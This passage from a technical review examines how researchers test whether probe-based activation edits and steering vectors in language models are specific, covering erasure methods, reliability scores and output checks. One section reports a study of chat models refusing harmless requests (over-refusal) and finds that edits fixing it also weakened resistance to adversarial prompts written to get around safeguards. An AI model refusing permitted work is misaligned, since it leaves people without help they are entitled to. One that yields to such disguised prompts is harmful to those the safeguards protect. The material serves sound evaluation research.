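Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper separation. Existing methods trace which components of a model make a particular next token likely. *Concept-targeted attribution* applies the same tracing to a probe's score, to find the components that make a concept readable. Palit and colleagues traced both for the same prompts and removed the components that appeared in only one of the two results. In Gemma-2-2B they found:

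| Concept | Components removed | Probe score, before → after | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Those for the probe only | 102.5 → 41.3 | 0% |
| Toxicity | Those for the token only | 102.5 → 101.8 | 100% |
| Truthfulness | Those for the probe only | 41.9 → 29.8 | 25% |
| Truthfulness | Those for the token only | 41.9 → 41.8 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues removed components that they had selected for contributing to the toxicity score, so the score was expected to fall. The informative result is that the next token never changed. The difference between the effect on the probe's score and the effect on the output was smaller for truthfulness. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the components for the truthfulness probe left even the probe's score almost unchanged. Their measure of the output is also coarse, because an edit could change the probabilities of many tokens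 and still count as having no effect if the most likely token stayed the same.

### Ignored on these inputs, used on others

A probe's report of damage may look like a false alarm on one set of inputs but be correct on another. In the bird classifier, an edit might damage the beak information without changing the answer for any species that the wings alone identify. The damage would affect the answer only when the network had to distinguish between two black-winged species. Likewise, a network that normally uses one copy of a concept might rely on the other copy when part of the bird is hidden. In Grant and colleagues' example, an edit's effect depends on a later context signal, so the same edited activation can be harmless in one context and harmful in another.

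Gradients don't remove this problem, because each gradient describes one output on one input. Averaging over inputs can hide damage, since an edit that raises the output on half of them and lowers it by the same amount on the rest has an average effect of zero. A researcher who calls a probe's report of damage a false alarm therefore needs to specify which outputs and inputs the claim covers.

Palit and colleagues describe a prompt in which a report on harassment quotes a toxic message and then continues, "The platform...". The model may predict "removed", a harmless word, while still representing the quotation as toxic. If an edit erased that representation without changing the next word, a toxicity probe would report damage that looks like a false alarm. But the next word might never have depended on the toxicity score, and the edit could change the model's answer if a user then asked whether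 the quoted message was abusive.

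## How far does a separately trained probe solve the problem?

A checking probe with its own weights can give a different reading from the editing probe, so an edit that leaves the editing probe's reading unchanged can still fail the check. But the two probes may share training examples, correlated labels and the limits of linear classifiers. Canby and colleagues designed a framework that removes the shared examples and the correlation, and later researchers have reused it.

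### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby and colleagues edited BERT's activations in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT has to supply the verb. The target concept is the number of the subject, singular for "boy". The non-target concept is the number of the noun just before the gap, plural for "keys", which does not affect the verb's form in English grammar. They used 40 per cent of their Wikipedia sentences to train the editing probes, a separate 40 per cent to train the checking probes, and the last 20 per cent to test the edits.

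Their scores compare lists of probabilities by *total variation distance* (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For a yes-or-no concept, that is just the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". *Completeness* measures how fully an edit changed the target concept:

completeness = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, intended value)

If the edit should make the subject plural and the checking probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. An edit that removes a concept has a different goal, an even split between its k possible values. Since no reading can be further than 1 − 1/k from an even split, the formula rescales the distance:

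completeness = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × TV(reading after the edit, even split)

*Selectivity* measures how little the reading of a non-target concept moved:

selectivity = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, reading before the edit) / m

Here m is the furthest that the reading could have moved from its starting point. A reading that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 could have fallen by 0.8, so its selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

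reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness. The harmonic mean of the two scores is therefore about 0, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.5.

"Selectivity" is also used in the literature to describe probes rather than edits. Hewitt and Liang used it in 2019 for the gap between a probe's accuracy on a real property and its accuracy on a nonsense one.

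The formulas' reliability depends on the probes that supply the readings. In the earlier two-coordinate example, raising λ from 0.8 to 3.2 nearly doubled the damage to the output that depends on the beak. The table gives two scores for each of those edits, one based on the editing probe's own beak readings and one based on a clean beak probe's readings. The clean probe has weights (0, 5), so it reads only the coordinate that the output uses. Its starting reading is also 0.80.

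| Setting | Change in B-output | Completeness | Selectivity, editing probe | Selectivity, clean probe | Reliability, editing probe | Reliability, clean probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.8 | −0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| λ = 3.2 | −1.04 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

By the editing probe's readings, the more harmful edit is the more reliable one. The clean probe reverses the order.

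### What each precaution buys

Training a clean probe requires more than fresh data. The earlier edit (2, −1.5) held the beak probe fixed and lowered the B-output by 1.5. Suppose the beak probe's slant comes entirely from a correlation between wing colour and beak length in the training photographs, and that there are plenty of photographs.

| Checking probe for "long beak" | Weights | Change in its score |
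|---|---|---|
| The editing probe itself | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| New probe, new photographs, same correlation | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
| New probe, new photographs, no correlation | (0, 1) | −1.5 |

New photographs alone don't help here. Only the probe trained without the correlation detects the damage.

Canby and colleagues discarded sentences until the two concepts were independent, while keeping each value as common as before. They had good reason to do this, because in their test sentences the subject was singular about 76 per cent of the time when the nearby noun was singular, but only 56 per cent of the time when that noun was plural.

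Balancing a dataset usually means discarding some of it. In a set of 100 bird photographs, 40 might show black wings and a long beak, 40 brown wings and a short beak, and 10 each of the other two combinations. Balancing them leaves 10 of each kind, so the researcher discards 60. If no species in the dataset had black wings and a short beak, no subset would be balanced, and someone would have to find or make new pictures. The method also requires labels for both concepts, so it can't remove a correlation with an unlabelled concept. Nor does it remove any slant that the probe acquired by cancelling noise.

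### Scores on BERT and Llama

Even with these precautions, the edits that Canby and colleagues tested were far from specific. They were the reflection method of Ravfogel and colleagues (AlterRep), the repeated projection of *Null It Out* (INLP), and several edits based on nonlinear probes. One of the nonlinear edits, FGSM, moves every coordinate by the same small amount, in whichever direction brings the probe's output closer to the intended value.

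*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using sentences from the same collection. It also introduced HDMI, an edit that uses no probe and instead follows the gradient of the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability, in that order, for edits at the final layer.

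| Edit | BERT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 / 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 |
| FGSM | 0.89 / 0.40 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 |
| INLP | 0.33 / 0.78 / 0.46 | – |
| HDMI | – | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 |

The BERT column shows each method at its most reliable strength. The ranking of the methods varies by layer and model. In BERT's first nine layers, the nonlinear edits were more reliable than AlterRep. In the small model Pythia-70M, AlterRep's selectivity fell to 0.32, and FGSM overtook it in reliability.

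Canby and colleagues also compared the scores with BERT's behaviour. Without an edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form 98.6 per cent of the time. More reliable edits generally reduced this accuracy more, and AlterRep reduced it to almost zero at most strengths. That is good evidence for completeness, because an edit that really changes the subject's number should make BERT choose the wrong verb.

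The trend isn't evidence for selectivity, and Canby and colleagues themselves attribute it largely to completeness. The nonlinear edits lowered accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity much lower. An edit that scrambled the activation could also lower accuracy. Validating the selectivity score would require an output that depends on the non-target concept, but the verb was chosen because it shouldn't depend on that concept.

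For HDMI, the model's next-word prediction is the circular test and the checking probes are the more independent one, which reverses their usual roles. At the final layer, the difference between the two verbs' scores is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and HDMI edits the activation by moving it along those weights.

Some of the selectivity scores on Llama and Pythia are suspiciously high. Khorasani and colleagues also used sets of templated sentences, where the non-target concept was the kind of preposition that appeared most recently. On one set, which tests reflexive pronouns after a relative clause, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 on both models. A likely reason is that the preposition hardly varies in those sentences, and a probe trained on only one label would tend to keep predicting it whatever the edit does.

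### An edit that no linear probe can fault

Separate data and independent labels still leave the limits of linear probes. *LEACE* makes this limit exact. For a yes-or-no concept, let μ be the average activation, g the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and w = Σ⁻¹g the weights of the least-squares probe. The general formula then reduces to

z′ = z − g × [w·(z − μ)] / (w·g)

The edit measures the concept with the filter w from the previous section and subtracts it along the pattern g. In that section's numerical example, the filter was (1, 2) and the pattern pointed along (1, 0), so the edit changes an activation (z₁, z₂) to (−2z₂, z₂). It moves both class averages, (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), to (0, 0).

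If every class has the same average activation, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy loss that most probes minimise in training. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is never lower than the loss at that class's average score. Because the score is linear in the activation, equal class averages give equal average scores, and replacing every score with that shared average can't increase the loss. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant guess under cross-entropy loss, the class averages must be equal.

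A new linear probe trained on different photographs with perfectly balanced labels is independent of the editor in every way that Canby and colleagues arranged, but it would still detect only small sampling differences.

The theorem concerns loss, not accuracy, which leaves a small gap: a linear classifier can sometimes still be accurate after the edit. Suppose one edited coordinate is always 0 for short-beaked birds, while for long-beaked birds it is −1 90 per cent of the time and 9 the rest. Both averages are 0, so ordinary training gives the coordinate no weight, but a linear classifier with its threshold at −0.5 would classify 95 per cent of a balanced sample correctly.

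Two edits can pass the same linear check and do very different amounts of damage. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method, can give the same guarantee as LEACE without adjusting for correlations between coordinates. *LEACE* compares the two by erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models. Both edits would pass a check with a new linear probe for parts of speech, but in LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Some of the rise is intended, because a model that can't tell nouns from verbs will predict text badly. But both methods remove the same linearly readable information, so the extra loss under SAL probably comes from damage to something else, which is also the paper's explanation.

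### Attacking an edit with several kinds of probe

Researchers need a different family of probe to get a test that an edit like this can fail. The same problem recurs with nonlinear probes, since *LEACE* reports that edits designed to defeat one kind of nonlinear classifier tend not to defeat others. It also conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, an activation could contain a concept in encrypted form.

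*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* checks its edit more rigorously. The edit passes activations through a network trained to keep everything except one concept, such as gender in short biographies. For the main check, the researchers trained a neural-network probe with five hidden layers three times from different starting points and counted the highest accuracy as the leak. They then tested the same edited activations with a separate four-layer network, a support vector machine with curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

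Always guessing the more common gender is right for 53.7 per cent of the biographies. The support vector machine beat that by 0.6 points, and the nearest-neighbour classifier beat it by 3.1. Choosing the most successful of several attacks makes the test harder to pass, but the paper also reports the best of five training runs of the edit, which makes the test easier to pass.

The researchers added a test that doesn't depend on training a classifier. It measures the statistical dependence between activations and labels, then shuffles the labels 500 times to see how much dependence arises by chance. At the 5 per cent level, about one sample in 20 should fail even if the erasure is perfect. On two sets of tweets, where the erased concept was dialect, they ran the test on 20 separate samples of each size:

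| Activations | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit, both sets | 20 of 20 fail | 20 of 20 fail | 20 of 20 fail |
| After the edit, first set | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| After the edit, second set | 0 | 4 | 10 |

With enough data, the test shows that some information about dialect survived the edit, even though training penalised an approximate version of the same dependence measure. The test therefore isn't fully independent of the editor, but a training penalty doesn't determine the result the way LEACE's exact constraint does, at least on new data.

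All of these attacks test for the concept that the edit was meant to erase. A user who wants to know whether beak length survived the edit has to repeat them for that concept, this time hoping that the probes succeed. A probe that still reads beak length accurately shows that the information survived, but the downstream network may need it in a form that only some probes can read.

### Frozen and retrained probes

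A *frozen* checking probe is trained on unedited activations and then applied to edited ones without further training. A *retrained* probe is trained on the edited activations. Canby and colleagues used frozen probes, while the attacks on erasure in the last section used retrained ones.

The two can give completely different results for the same edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* reports both for edits meant to make Qwen2.5-7B's activations on toxic prompts look non-toxic. A retrained probe's chance accuracy is 50 per cent, and the prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity 71.4 per cent of the time.

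| Edit | Toxic prompts that a frozen probe calls non-toxic | Retrained probe's accuracy on the original label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% |
| Match the class averages | 79.5% | 99.2% |
| Add a fixed direction | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Match averages and covariances | 93.7% | 71.3% |
| Decode with the label changed | 92.9% | 77.1% |

Adding a fixed direction almost always changed the frozen probe's prediction to the intended label, but a probe retrained after the edit could recover the original label perfectly, which retraining could not achieve before the edit. The edit probably moved toxic and non-toxic activations differently, creating a new difference between them that a new probe can learn.

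Both readings are valid. The frozen probe shows how a classifier that stays unchanged after the edit would label the edited activation. This suits the bird user, because the downstream network also stays unchanged. An experiment with Llama-2-7B supports this choice. After the researchers added a fixed direction to change the gender in a biography, a retrained probe recovered the original gender 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model's own output layer ranked words of the new gender higher in 92.6 per cent of cases.

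The retrained probe shows whether someone training a new classifier could still find the information. This makes it a suitable test for edits meant to protect privacy or prevent discrimination, where other people may train their own classifiers on the edited activations. In *LEACE*, erasing gender from BERT's activations reduced the typical gap between a profession classifier's success rates for men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158.

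A retrained probe gives stronger evidence when it succeeds than when it fails. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which studies how to remove memorised text from language models, treats a probe that still classifies after the removal as evidence that the stored structure survived. If the probe fails, the structure may still be there in a form that kind of probe can't detect.

The ideal score also depends on whether the probe is frozen or retrained. In the test sentences of Canby and colleagues, 69.8 per cent of subjects are singular. If an edit removed all information about number, a retrained probe would learn to give "singular" a probability of 0.698 for every sentence. Canby and colleagues instead expect a frozen probe to give singular and plural equal probability, since the activation should no longer favour either value. They acknowledge that the right goal depends on the purpose of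 the edit.

### Readings on unfamiliar activations

A frozen probe may not produce an even split, however well the edit works. Suppose that an edit removes every trace of the subject's number, and that the frozen probe gives all the resulting activations a score of 2. The probe then assigns "singular" a probability of 0.88 for every sentence, and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.24. This low value wrongly suggests that much of the concept is left.

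INLP's completeness of 0.33 is hard to interpret. AlterRep, which Canby and colleagues built from the same classifiers, scored 1.00. They suggest that the frozen probes handle AlterRep better because its edited activations resemble those of a real sentence, one with "boys" in place of "boy". Every English subject has number, so the probes have no example of what INLP tries to produce. Canby and colleagues regard this as a fault of removal edits in general, but it could equally be a fault of the measurement, and their data can't separate the two. INLP may also have left some number information behind, as it often does.

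Probes can fail even on ordinary inputs that differ from their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes failed on inputs as simple as negated statements. An edited activation can differ from the training data much more than a negated statement does.

Researchers can at least report how far an edit moves the activation. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) does so for a network that plans short round trips through 100 points. It compares the edited activation with the original in three ways:

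| Strength of edit | Length relative to the original | Cosine with the original | Size of edit relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

At the highest strength, the edit is half as long as the activation, so a frozen probe deserves less trust there. But a smaller edit doesn't guarantee that the probe is reliable. If the original activation is long and barely varies in some direction, an edit of 15 per cent of its length could still be many times the usual spread in that direction. Measures of overall distance also did badly at recognising planted hidden pathways in Liu and Chen's experiments.

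### Testing the checking probe

A researcher can test a probe before using it to judge an edit, usually by measuring its accuracy. But a probe can classify every bird correctly and still give weight to wing colour, as the maximum-margin probe described earlier does.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measured this kind of slant in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein calls the unwanted concept the nuisance, and tests a probe by rewriting the input text so that only the nuisance changes. In one case, the probe separates surgeons from nurses, and the rewritten biography has different pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. The *nuisance sensitivity* is

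(average change in score when only the nuisance changes) / (average gap in score between the two target classes)

A value of 0 means that changing the nuisance causes no overall shift in the score, and 1 means that it moves the score as much as changing the target does. Two language models screened the rewritten texts for unintended changes. Klein also made *placebo* edits, which swap neutral words for synonyms, to see how much the score moves when neither concept changes. These edits typically shifted the score by 0.01 to 0.06.

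Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes per case on data where the nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
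| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Equally accurate probes differed up to several-fold in nuisance sensitivity. Across the cases, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, so choosing a more accurate probe wouldn't reliably help. Confirming that a probe responds to its own concept wouldn't reliably help either. When the opinion of the service changed, the outputs of the most accurate restaurant probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 of the gap, about as much as they should, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

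Training on data without the correlation removed most of the effect, which supports the precaution Canby and colleagues took. The most accurate probes then had a nuisance sensitivity within 0.08 of zero, except on the restaurant reviews, where it reached 0.28 for Qwen. Some shifts in that case also cancelled because they went in opposite directions, so the typical average was only 0.07 even though the typical shift was 0.25 in size.

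Klein attributes part of this remainder to overlap between the directions that encode different concepts. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. In a simulation with uncorrelated labels, increasing the overlap between two directions raised nuisance sensitivity by more than 0.8 while accuracy barely changed. A decorrelated beak probe could therefore still be sensitive to the wings if the network encodes the two in similar directions.

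Klein also offers an easier way to choose a probe, which needs labels for the nuisance but no rewritten texts. It scores each probe only on examples where the nuisance contradicts the usual pattern, such as male nurses and female surgeons. For Qwen, choosing by this score lowered the sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.13 and to food from 0.69 to 0.54. When the candidates included probes trained after projecting out the nuisance, the figures fell to 0.03 and 0.34, with almost no loss of accuracy.

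For a checking probe, the most important nuisance is the concept that the edit changes. The bird user should test the beak probe on black-winged birds with short beaks and brown-winged birds with long ones, then recolour the wings in some photographs and check whether the probe's beak reading changes. Recolouring part of the background would be the placebo.

Passing such a test is useful evidence, but only about the nuisances that someone thought to name. The rewritten texts are also imperfect, since both judges accepted only 41 per cent of the restaurant edits, and the measured sensitivities there depended noticeably on which edits Klein kept. A more important limit for activation edits is that every rewritten text or recoloured photograph produces an activation that the network computes naturally, so the test can't show how the probe responds to activations that only an edit can produce.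 Klein also measured what the probes respond to in the text, not what the models do with it.

Emneby and colleagues call a probe *intervention-faithful* if shifting its concept by a chosen amount changes the output as much as the true relationship predicts. Someone could therefore test the checking probe on the model by using it to make an edit and seeing whether the output responds. If it doesn't, the probe may have what they call dead weight, meaning large weights on directions that have almost no effect on the output. In the worked example, the beak probe (0.6, 0.8) has 36 per cent of its squared weight on the first coordinate, which has no effect on the B-output.

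## What can a check on the network's outputs show, and what does it miss?

A behavioural check runs the downstream network on the edited activations, which a probe reading does not do. The researcher picks outputs that depend on the non-target concept, confirms that the unedited network gets them right, then runs the same inputs with the edit and compares the results. If the edit left the concept alone, those outputs should stay the same.

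### Asking a language model about Paris

Checking a language model's outputs is fairly easy, because a researcher can ask about a concept directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *RAVEL* for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each city, they ask Llama-2-7B about six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Suppose the target concept is the country Paris is in, and the edit should change it to Japan.

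1. Keep only cities and question wordings that the unedited model handles well. It should place Paris in France and in Europe, and name French as the language.
2. Give the model a sentence about another city, "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of "Tokyo".
3. Put a question about Paris to the model. At the last token of "Paris", take out the part of the activation that the method under test has identified as "country", and insert the same part from Tokyo.
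4. Ask for the country. The edit succeeds if the answer is "Japan".
5. Make the same edit while asking about the other five attributes. The edit is specific if the model still answers "Europe", "French" and so on.

Many pairs of cities then give two scores:

cause = share of country questions that get the other city's country

isolation = share of answers about another attribute that stay the same, averaged over the other attributes

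Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the "country" part. One uses linear probes, trained as in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, and swaps the directions that the probes read. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) instead searches for directions whose swap changes the model's answer. A multi-task version, MDAS, also rewards directions that leave the other answers alone. On cities that the methods had not seen in training, the scores for "country" were:

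| Method | Cause | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 55.8% | 38.2% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% |
| MDAS | 65.6% | 82.7% |

The probe-derived edit disturbed about 62 per cent of the other answers, more than the share of country answers it changed correctly. Accurate probes didn't prevent this. Linear probes at layer 7 were close to perfect for every attribute when the test used familiar cities with new question wordings, but the edit, which Huang and colleagues made at layer 16, left only 22.4 per cent of the other answers unchanged.

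The two scores are more useful separately than combined, because RAVEL combines them with an ordinary average, which gives about 50 per cent to an edit that does nothing. The harmonic mean in the reliability score avoids this problem. Over all five kinds of entity, the linear probes averaged 48.8 per cent on unseen entities, which is close to that figure of 50 per cent.

### The same check on a bird classifier

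Nobody can ask the bird classifier how long a beak is, since its only outputs are species. But species labels come with attribute labels, so the beak question has to go through them. Take four species that cover every combination of wing colour and beak length, and a photograph of a black-winged, long-beaked bird whose wings look brown. The user corrects the wings with one of two edits, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

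| | Black wings, long beak | Black wings, short beak | Brown wings, long beak | Brown wings, short beak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Edit 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Edit 2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Both edits make the right species the top answer and reduce the prediction loss considerably, so both would have good intervenability scores. They differ only in the odds within a wing colour. Before either edit, the classifier favoured the long beak by 4 to 1 among black-winged species. Edit 1 keeps those odds, and edit 2 cuts them to 1.5 to 1.

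The total probability of all long-beaked species is simpler to check, but it can change even when an edit does no damage. Suppose three in four black-winged species have long beaks, but only one in four brown-winged species do. A classifier that can't distinguish the species within each group would give long-beaked species a total probability of 0.25 for brown wings and 0.75 for black. Perfectly correcting brown wings to black would therefore triple the total.

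An image version of the cause score could be the share of photographs in which the top species has the corrected wing colour. Isolation could be the share in which the odds between matched species move by less than some limit. Matching the species is the hard part because each has 112 attributes. Two birds that differ in beak length nearly always differ in other ways too, so a shift in their odds might come from the breast or the tail. Averaging over many pairs helps if the other differences don't all shift the odds in the same direction. If every pair with matching wings also has matching beaks, none of the classifier's outputs can show whether the edit damaged the beak information.

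### Narrow tests and wider ones

An edit that passes the plain factual questions about Paris might still fail on other kinds of input. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this for edits meant to stop over-refusal, in which chat models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used four models and five editing methods, one of which adds the weights of a linear probe. For each edit, they measured the model's general ability, its refusal of openly harmful requests, and its refusal of harmful requests inside adversarial prompts that people had written to get around a model's safeguards.

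General ability and refusal of openly harmful requests mostly held up, so a researcher who tested only those would have called most of the edits safe. But every method made every model less resistant to the adversarial prompts, which disguise harmful requests, even though the researchers had designed the edits to preserve refusals of harmful requests. When Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations, the disguised requests lay close to harmless ones. This may explain the result, because an edit that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests would also make it more willing to answer the disguised ones.

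Counting more kinds of side effect can also change which method looks best. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of getting two Gemma models to include a given concept in their answers. On existing benchmarks, some activation edits had beaten asking for the concept in the prompt. One earlier benchmark measured side effects only in fluency and instruction following. Yang and colleagues added tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety. With those included, no activation edit expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall. Side effects also tended to be larger for prompts in languages other than English, while the intended effect often survived.

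Long lists of unrelated abilities can still miss a concept's closest relatives. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, designed the *competing-target test* for this case. They wanted to know whether a vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, gives a model's moral advice a Kantian character or just makes it more philosophical. Their control is a vector built in the same way for a rival, act utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. A judge model scores every answer for both frameworks on a scale from 0 to 1, and then

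specificity = target's score under its own vector − target's score under the rival's vector

Suppose a model's answers average 0.30 for Kantian reasoning. The Kantian vector raises this score to 0.50, and a random vector doesn't change it. If the utilitarian vector raises the score to 0.48, the Kantian vector's specificity is only 0.02, so the increase is weak evidence of control over Kantian reasoning in particular.

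Xu and Sun built 48 vectors for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded activations under an instruction that defined one ethical framework and under a neutral instruction, then used the difference to compute a vector in one of three ways, such as taking the weights of a linear classifier. They decided in advance that a specificity below 1/12, or about 0.083, would be too small to matter. Switching the framework in the prompt changed the same score by 0.74 to 0.98. With the vectors, the upper limit of the estimated specificity was at most 0.05 in every configuration. In some cases, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors made a model write the same answer word for word.

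The geometry of the two vectors explains much of this. Both consist mainly of a shared part that amounts to a request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5 to 8 per cent of their squared length differs between them. A classifier that separates Kantian from neutral instructions can do so almost entirely with the shared part.

Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, which have less in common, passed this test in all three models at twice their natural length, with 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting. The evidence on ethics is narrower than the number of vectors suggests, because the main comparison used only eight moral dilemmas. Xu and Sun repeated the most important configuration on 24 more dilemmas and got the same result.

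### When the edit pushes the answer itself

Output checks can be circular too, as with HDMI, the edit that moves an activation along the weights behind the scores of two verb forms. More generally, if u_A and u_B are a language model's final-layer weights for two possible answers, an edit δ at that layer changes A's lead over B, ignoring a final rescaling, by

δ·(u_A − u_B)

The arithmetic is the same as for a probe reading. An edit along u_A − u_B increases answer A's lead over answer B on every question. An edit at right angles to that direction leaves the lead unchanged, so a check using those two answers will find nothing wrong. At earlier layers the result is less certain, because the later layers also react to the edit.

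*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) describes an edit that seems to work this way. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice. But it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice. It recognised none of 4,957 contradictions.

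They built a vector from the difference between activations in successful and failed runs, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Accuracy on the contradictions rose to 100 per cent. The edit could not have side effects on the other questions, because in this experiment they applied it only to questions where "contradiction" was the right answer.

The *cross-rule transfer* test applies the same vector to questions the model already answers well. Accuracy on these fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" to 298 of 500. Suppose a model favours "entailment" by 4 points when the right answer is "contradiction", and by 5 points when "entailment" is right. An edit that adds 6 points to "contradiction" would correct the model's answer in the first case but make it wrong in the second. An ordinary test for side effects, such as a set of trivia questions, wouldn't reveal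 this, because the answers are rarely "entailment" or "contradiction".

Two further experiments support this explanation. On three other reasoning tasks, with 100 questions each, adding a constant directly to the answer label's score gave the same accuracy as the vector. Yuan and Vlachos also got the full improvement when they applied the vector only while the model wrote its final label, whereas applying it only during the preceding reasoning had no effect. They recommend measuring the angle between the vector and the label weights, but don't report the angle themselves.

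A weaker edit might have done less damage. In Yuan and Vlachos's comparison of strengths, accuracy was perfect from 0.25 to 1 and collapsed only at 1.5, the strength they chose for the main test. They nevertheless write that no strength repaired the contradictions without ruining the mastered questions.

The overlap between an edit and the words used to score it probably varies by subject. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, estimated which direction at a middle layer does most to make the model write a concept's name, for two reasoning models. Vectors for emotions had an average cosine of 0.06 with that direction in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts, the median was 0.02 and 0.01, close to what unrelated directions would give. Researchers have taken such alignment as a sign that a vector captures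 its concept, but it also makes counting the concept's name in the output a more circular test. The test is therefore slightly more circular for emotions than for mathematics, although even 0.09 is a small overlap.

Training can also make an output check circular. MDAS scored high on isolation after being trained to keep unchanged the same attributes that the score measures. The score is still informative because Huang and colleagues tested MDAS on new cities, but it is not evidence about attributes outside the training objective, such as a city's population.

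Unlike a circular probe check, a circular output check can still show that the model gave the wanted outputs. In the contradiction experiment, the model gave the right labels, which is enough for someone who only wanted those labels on those questions. But this does not show that the model had learned to reason about contradictions, or that the edit would be harmless elsewhere.

### Changes that the score doesn't register

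Most of these tests compare answers, and an answer can stay the same even when an edit moves the network a long way towards a different one. Suppose a model favours "Europe" over "Asia" by 8 points on a log scale, and an edit reduces this lead to 3. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "Europe" falls from 99.97 to 95.3 per cent. RAVEL would count this as perfect isolation because the top answer hasn't changed. If the lead had started at 4, the same edit would have reduced it to −1 and changed the answer. Measuring the lead would show a drop of 5 points in both cases. Counting answers therefore misses damage to confident predictions and can exaggerate it for uncertain ones, where a tiny shift is enough to change the answer. Harada and Hamada's count of spillover between personality traits has the same weakness.

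A test can also miss damage if the model's score was already too low to fall. In the over-refusal study, one of the models scored zero on a mathematics test before any edit because it ignored the required answer format, so no edit could have lowered its score. Goyal and Daumé therefore regraded the answers more leniently, and the edited and unedited models then did about equally well.

When the output is free text, a person or a model has to judge it and may miss a change. Gangloff's study directly compares a judge's choices with an internal measure. While a model wrote about one mathematical concept, Gangloff added the vector for a broader concept that includes it, as topological spaces include metric spaces. A second language model then picked which of the steered and unsteered texts was more about the broader concept. Gangloff also fed the finished text back through the first model without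 the edit and measured how far the average activation had moved along the broader concept's vector. To calibrate the judge, Gangloff inserted a sentence about the broader concept, without naming it, into unsteered texts.

| Change to the text | Internal measure (standard deviations) | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted sentence | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Steering | +0.21 | 0.00 to +0.01 |

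The judge noticed the inserted sentence but not the steering, although steering moved the internal measure further.

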